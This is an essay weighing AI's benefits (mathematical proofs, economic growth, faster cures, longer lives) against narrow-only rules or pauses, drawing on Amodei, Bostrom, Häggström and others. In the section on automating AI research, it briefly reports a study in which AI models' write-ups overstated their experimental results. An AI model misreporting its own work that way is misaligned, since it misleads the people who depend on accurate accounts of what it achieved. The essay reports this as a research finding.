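In 2024 the best AI results in competition mathematics came from specialised systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it could train on millions of problems with every attempt checked automatically. But it relied on a version of Gemini, Google's general model, to translate those problems into Lean. A year later, general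 models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

General models then moved from contest problems to research. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof also settled two other central conjectures. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), included a version of the proof in Lean.

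Theorem proving suits a narrow tool about as well as any task could, because a developer can state the input and output exactly and a computer can score each attempt. General models still overtook specialist provers. One likely reason is that a hard proof may need an idea from a distant field, which a system trained on many fields is more likely to find. Another is that companies spent far more on general models, in which case a specialist prover with the same budget might have kept up. If breadth was the advantage, a rule allowing only narrow tools would give up some discoveries, however much was spent on specialist provers.

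The economic loss is easy to exaggerate, since most theorems take decades to affect production, if they ever do. Lean itself would remain, because it is ordinary software. Nothing comparable has happened to AlphaFold, whose advantage comes from laboratory data on protein shapes that training on general text can't replace.

Research on AI is closer to the economy, and general models have done less well at its most creative part. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew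 of the human method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

When a model proves an existing conjecture, the problem has already been chosen and the proof is either right or wrong. Someone looking for a better training method has to decide what to try, notice which results matter and drop bad ideas early. Narrow tools can't do this and general systems so far do it badly, so a rule allowing only narrow tools would give up less in this kind of research than the results in mathematics suggest. It would still give up coding assistants, which the people who build narrow tools also use, so the next AlphaFold would probably take longer to build.

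Research has weak links too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2017 model in which AI replaces people in generating ideas, but the sectors that are hard to improve still limit growth. A laboratory with unlimited hypotheses would still have to test them, as drug trials and A-Lab's misidentified powders show.

### Who receives the growth

When a firm's costs fall, competition should force it to lower its prices, which benefits customers even if they have never used AI. This hasn't happened yet on any visible scale. Carollo and colleagues find that data-centre demand has raised memory chip prices and that software has also become more expensive, by enough to raise overall inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that data-centre investment pushes interest rates up, though weak housing investment has offset this for now. The clearest gain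 for consumers so far is free AI assistants, whose value GDP largely leaves out.

Owners of capital have gained sooner, especially those who own the companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on. Aghion and Bunel worry that these owners will keep too much of the gains. A few large companies already control much of the data and computing power, and could keep out rivals that would otherwise bring prices down. Narrow tools need less computing power, so more companies could afford to make them. A narrow-only rule might therefore make profits smaller but spread them more widely.

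The results for workers have been mixed. Aghion and Bunel report that the customer service agents in Acemoglu's calculation, who used an assistant that suggested replies, became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found in *Generative AI at Work* that new agents' productivity rose by about a third while the most experienced agents gained almost nothing, apparently because the assistant passed on what good agents already knew. But a novice who becomes more productive doesn't necessarily earn more, and the employer may need fewer novices.

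There are signs of this among young workers. In a Stanford study published in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed so far. In the weak-link model, workers whose tasks machines can't do, such as electricians, may see their wages rise even if they never use AI, because everyone else's extra output makes their work scarcer.

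An experiment in Kenya suggests that AI doesn't always help the people who are behind. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 small business owners either a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp or a standard business guide. After several months, the adviser had made no difference to sales and profits on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start did about 15% better with the adviser, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

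The struggling owners asked for help with harder problems, which may explain the difference. Good advice on a failing shop is hard to give, and trying the wrong idea can ruin an owner with no money to spare. Customer service agents had an easier job, since they could see at once whether a suggested reply fitted the question. A narrow-only rule would have denied the stronger Kenyan businesses a gain and spared the weaker ones a loss. GPT-4 is old now, though, and a better AI adviser might adjust its advice for a business that can't afford to experiment.

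Governments receive part of any growth as tax. The Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year would make the American economy about 1% larger after ten years. If the federal government collected roughly a sixth of that, it would close about 3% of this year's projected deficit of $1.853 trillion (Kitco, *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says*, 2026). Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points a year would close about a fifth. The people who depend most on public money, such as pensioners, therefore have a stake in which forecast is right, even if they have no interest in AI.

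Later generations stand to gain most, because growth compounds. An extra 0.3 percentage points a year is too small to notice in any one year, but after 30 years incomes are about 9% higher:

$$1.003^{30}\approx1.094$$

Suppose that a restriction delays this extra growth by ten years. After 30 years, incomes are about 6% higher instead of 9%. If AI mainly makes production cheaper and the boost stops after 30 years, the restricted economy catches up in year 40, and only the people alive in between have lost anything. If AI mainly improves research and the boost is permanent, everyone born afterwards is about 3% poorer than they would have been, although still richer than people are today. Someone who is 75 now would see little of the extra growth with or without the delay.

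## Rapid cures and much longer lives

A 75-year-old who would not live to see much of any extra economic growth might care a great deal about a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and even more about a treatment for ageing. Most people who expect such treatments soon expect them to come from superintelligence or something close to it. Nobody can measure this benefit yet, so the evidence consists of forecasts, arguments about what slows biological research, and models of how much danger would be worth accepting for it.

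### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicts that within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", medicine and biology would advance as far as people alone would have taken them in 50 to 100 years. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies.

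Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, most of them new ways to measure or alter living things. CRISPR is one example. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a lack of talent held back such discoveries more than a lack of experiments did. He guesses that powerful AI could make them ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

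From this he infers several likely results. Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and prevent Alzheimer's, though they might not be able to repair the brains of people who already have it. Cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. People could live to about 150.

Two of these don't follow from the compression alone. Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and that this puts most cancer on course to disappear this century anyway. But at that rate, the death rate would fall by 87% in a hundred years, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. It rose mainly because fewer children died, and he acknowledges that a second doubling would require slowing ageing itself. His evidence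 that longer lives are biologically possible comes from animals. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years.

Narrow tools alone would do little of this. Amodei's argument is about a "virtual biologist" that chooses the questions, designs the experiments, and carries them out with robots or by instructing people, as a professor directs graduate students. He says the most common misunderstanding of his argument is to imagine AI as a better way of analysing data. He mentions AlphaFold as a sign of what AI can do in biology, and describes it as a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

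### What would slow it down

Amodei doesn't expect instant cures, because he sees five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Researchers often lack clear data. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws and habits slow progress, and physics makes some things impossible. He expects powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish, but he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a hundred years of progress into one.

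He is more hopeful about clinical trials, the main bottleneck in drug development. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a huge trial can detect the benefit. This argument is correct but incomplete. A trial needs roughly a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. He also cites the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

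In a later interview Amodei suggested that trials might take a year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on an unusually reliable type of laboratory rat, and about 84% of its phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials. Companies have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them have broken a bone, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

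Ageing is the extreme case, as Teslo points out. To show that a drug extends life, researchers would have to follow many people for decades. The COVID vaccine trials are a poor guide to how long this would take, because the virus was spreading so fast that volunteers caught it within months.

To shorten these trials, researchers would need a trustworthy marker, such as a blood test that shows how fast a person is ageing. Amodei guesses that this is the most important thing missing. Narrow tools are well suited to finding one, and statistical models can already estimate people's age from chemical marks on their DNA. But a drug might change those marks without slowing ageing. Even for osteoporosis, it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a marker. Teslo blames that delay on scattered data, poor incentives and slow regulation rather than on the science.

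In September 2026, Amodei was still predicting cures for most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible, and several doctors also objected, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, pointed out in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026) that cancer is more than one disease.

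The date is about the same as in the 2024 essay, where the most optimistic case put the cures between 2031 and 2036. But in the essay Amodei also expected some rare cancers to persist and wrote that everything he said could be wrong. He left those qualifications out of the passage that drew the criticism, and he was speaking to people he hoped would buy shares. The critics are probably right to doubt the date, since an Alzheimer's drug that nobody has discovered yet would have to pass every stage of testing by 2036. They have said less about whether powerful AI could bring the cures in 30 years instead of 80, which would still be an enormous benefit.

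### How much danger longer lives could justify

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how large that risk would have to be before people alive today should prefer never to build superintelligence. He compares them to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. It might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. The paper leaves out future generations and counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives.

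In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence works out, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year in rich countries, and at that rate forever, a person would live another 1,400 years on average ($1/0.0007$). If $x$ is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

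$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,\quad\text{or}\quad x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence cured diseases but couldn't stop ageing, and so added only 20 years, the threshold would be $1-40/60$, or about 33%. A figure closer to 33% is more appropriate for anyone who doubts that medicine can stop ageing.

The general rule is

$$x<1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

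Here $m_0$ is the chance of dying in a given year without superintelligence, and $m_1$ is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of life is $q_0$ before and $q_1$ after. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance. The rule therefore compares the quality-weighted years a person can expect now, $q_0/m_0$, with those they can expect from the gamble, $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1$. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, doubling the quality of life raises the threshold from 33% to 67%.

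Many people wouldn't take such a gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before. He uses a standard formula from economics, in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power $1-\gamma$, and sets $\gamma$ at 0.26, based on studies of how people value their health. In the simple model, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93%, or from 33% to 26% if the gain is only 20 years. Bostrom concludes that caution makes little difference overall, but a more cautious person might disagree, because with $\gamma$ at 0.8, even the prospect of 1,400 years would justify a risk of at most 51%.

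In 2024, the economist Charles Jones, who helped develop the weak-link model of growth, imagined a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a fixed chance of causing extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, but the planner will accept a much larger total risk if the AI also lowers death rates. A lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets the added chance of dying from AI, which extra wealth does poorly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of people die each year. If an AI halves that rate but adds a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction, the average person's chance of dying in a given year falls from 1% to about 0.8%.

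### How long to wait

Launching now or never are not the only options, because researchers could use a delay to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls steadily at a rate $r$. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

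years, or immediately if this is negative. Put another way, people should wait for as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk by more than the chance that they will die in that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. Discounting each future year by 3% shrinks the value of the extra centuries but hardly affects the value of the next few years, so it is a reason to be more careful. His formulas give these delays:

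| Risk at the start | Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

(The fall in risk is a share of what remains, so after a year of 10% progress a risk of 50% becomes 45%.)

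Without discounting, the longest delays come when safety research makes moderate progress. If it hardly progresses, waiting achieves little, and if it progresses quickly, the work is soon done. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life after a successful launch would be far better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants that life to start sooner.

The model probably overstates the risk of waiting. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average and a constant chance of dying, which means 2.5% would die each year, or about 200 million worldwide. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than a third as many. The gap arises because most deaths come late in life, so a typical 35-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade. With realistic death rates, the best delay for most people would be longer than the table suggests.

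The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the first system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. By his reasoning, each year of a freeze starting in 2026 would improve safety less than a year of pausing at that later point. He adds that a pause could go wrong in many ways, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent, so he says his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

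### The old, the sick and the poor

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's rule, a person who would otherwise have 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, one with 40 years left up to 33%, and one with only 5 years left up to 80%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy. The old and the sick may also die before a later, safer launch could help them.

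The sickest people may gain less from an immediate launch than Bostrom's argument suggests. In his model, death rates fall as soon as AI is launched, but Amodei expects even powerful AI to take five to ten years to produce the cures. A patient with a year to live would share the risk of an immediate launch and almost certainly die before any cure arrived. People who could expect to live another 10 or 20 years have the most to lose from any given delay.

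Bostrom notes that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich one, even though poor countries have younger populations. The argument that people in poor countries therefore stand to gain more from an early launch also assumes that the treatments will reach them. Amodei thinks medicines usually do reach people once they exist, but acknowledges that poverty could allow infectious diseases to persist in some places. Many new drugs currently go on sale in only a few countries. If treatments for ageing took 20 years to spread from rich countries to poor ones, today's poorest people would be the last to benefit, although they would have shared the danger from the start.

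Governments often give extra weight to people who are badly off, so that a year of life for someone unlucky counts for more than a year for someone fortunate. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*. It generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor then count for more. But that depends on what makes a person badly off, and Bostrom considers four ways of counting the years of a life:

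| A person is worse off if they ... | Who counts for more | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| have fewer years left | the old and the sick | earlier |
| have lived fewer years so far | the young | later |
| will have a shorter life in total | in rich countries, older people, especially those around 80 | earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| die before about 70, with later years adding little | the young | considerably later |

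Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's claims to treatment by the total length of their lives, and rejects counting only the years they have already lived. Suppose there is one dose of a treatment for a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old, each of whom would live to 50 with it and die at 30 without it. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim, and counting total length gives them equal claims. Children in rich countries do well on this measure because they can expect decades of medical progress.

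The "full cup" view, that a life is more or less complete at about 70, is a more serious challenge because it removes much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would trade no more than a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to live through the coming year, but much weaker evidence that they would want another thousand years or would risk everyone's life to get them.

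### If narrow tools slowed ageing

Bostrom acknowledges that his case for hurrying would be much weaker if people could live much longer without superintelligence, and that specialised AI or medical research without AI might make this possible. If it became clear that the yearly risk of dying from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, people might do best to postpone superintelligence for 50 years. They would face five years at today's risk and 45 years at a tenth of it, which together are about as dangerous as nine and a half years at today's risk. The delay would allow 50 years of safety research.

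Once people could be confident that the treatment was coming, they would have a longer life to protect and more time to spare, even before it existed.

Bostrom also ran a version in which death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as developers have the system ready. With a discount rate of 3%, the best pause became longer, but not dramatically, because people were still impatient for a better life and most of the safety gains came early. With a rate of 1.5%, the best pauses were longer, particularly when the risk was still high.

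This is the strongest argument in Bostrom's paper for trying narrow tools first, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are to succeed. Critics in an online discussion of the paper considered this a serious omission, since he models the progress of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and might be too expensive for most of the world at first, but that AI short of superintelligence could perhaps speed it up. In the paper he considers a breakthrough in longevity medicine more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, and a long freeze would delay it by that much.

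There is some reason to doubt that narrow tools could deliver much longer lives. Choosing the right target is already their weak point in drug discovery, and nobody is sure what the targets are for ageing. There are also no successful treatments for human ageing to train a tool on. A narrow tool could still contribute a great deal, for example by helping to find a reliable marker of ageing, which would let people test many existing drugs more quickly. A narrow-only rule or a freeze would therefore delay longer lives by an unknown amount, which could be anything from a few years to a century.

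### Whether everyone can wait

Aguirre, who would forbid superintelligence until developers can guarantee its safety, thinks people would lose little by waiting. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that if people wait, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", but that rushing could kill everyone. He adds that even the most promising cures would be of little use if AI led to war or the collapse of society.

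Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on how long the wait is. At 170,000 deaths a day, 310 million people would die in five years, or just under 4% of the world's population. In ten years it would be 620 million, or about one person in 13, and in 50 years well over a third. Aguirre's claim is therefore reasonable for a delay of a few years, if 96% counts as "almost everyone", but false for a delay of several decades. Aguirre sets no date, because nobody knows how long a guarantee would take.

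Those figures are upper limits, since some of the deaths would happen anyway. If a restriction delayed superintelligence's cures from 2040 to 2050, it would make no difference to people who died before 2040. The losers would be people who died in the 2040s of something those cures could have treated. They would have lost nothing by waiting if superintelligence did not extend life much, or killed everyone.

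Aguirre's claim is true in another sense if "everyone" includes people not yet born, because nearly all the people who could ever benefit from superintelligence would live after even a very long delay. Bostrom and Aguirre disagree about both the risk and whose lives to count.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees with Bostrom that a superintelligence on humanity's side would probably bring very long lives. But he finds Bostrom's paper reckless, and his first complaint is that it leaves out future generations, who were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says he has left them for a later paper. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone, particularly when policymakers may act on the published work.

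Even a small concern for future people changes the results considerably. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, as in one case in the table, someone who thinks only of their own lifespan would launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait nearly 20 years, by which time the risk is about 6%.

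Bostrom answered similar objections online. He said he wouldn't endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on people alive today than on future people. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but as Bostrom acknowledges, the result isn't a guide to what anyone should do.

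Häggström also objects that people want things other than a long and pleasant life. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Others point out that people want their children to grow up, want humanity to continue, and want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That may be true of time spent waiting, but it seems less true of extinction, which would kill them all.

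Another objection is that Bostrom's model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about the future of humanity should prefer it to the first, because some people would survive. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never called such a risk acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to develop. Both replies are reasonable, but the stronger they are, the less useful the 97% figure is for deciding whether to launch.

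Häggström's last main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a permanent ban. He worries that Amodei, among others, might go ahead without asking.

A vote would be fairer than a decision by a few companies, but it wouldn't protect everyone. Most voters are neither very old nor seriously ill, and they could choose a delay that the others wouldn't survive. Bostrom describes how the delay might continue indefinitely. If the people in charge are young and healthy enough to wait a few more decades, a new group with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them by the end of that time.

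### What older and poorer people say they want

If Bostrom is right about people's interests, older and poorer people should want fast AI more than others do. American surveys suggest the opposite, although they are several years old and none covered his exact bargain. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those under 30. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 47% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI that could do most economically useful tasks better than people, compared with 24% of those with incomes below $30,000.

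Many people may not want much longer lives. When Pew asked Americans in 2013 whether they would have treatment to slow ageing and live to at least 120, 56% said no and 38% said yes. Some who said no may have been imagining 40 extra years of frailty rather than youth.

Bostrom expects that what people say they want will often differ from what would benefit them. They may consider AI more dangerous than he does, care about their grandchildren, or never have thought about what superintelligence could do for them. A retired nurse who worries about AI is probably thinking of scams and automated phone lines, not a cure for ageing. Poorer people may also have noticed that new technology tends to reach them late and threaten their jobs first. Until a survey describes both the possible cures and the possible catastrophe, and then asks people how long they would wait, nobody can say whether the old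 and the poor want faster AI for the sake of longer lives, or claim to speak for them in demanding it.
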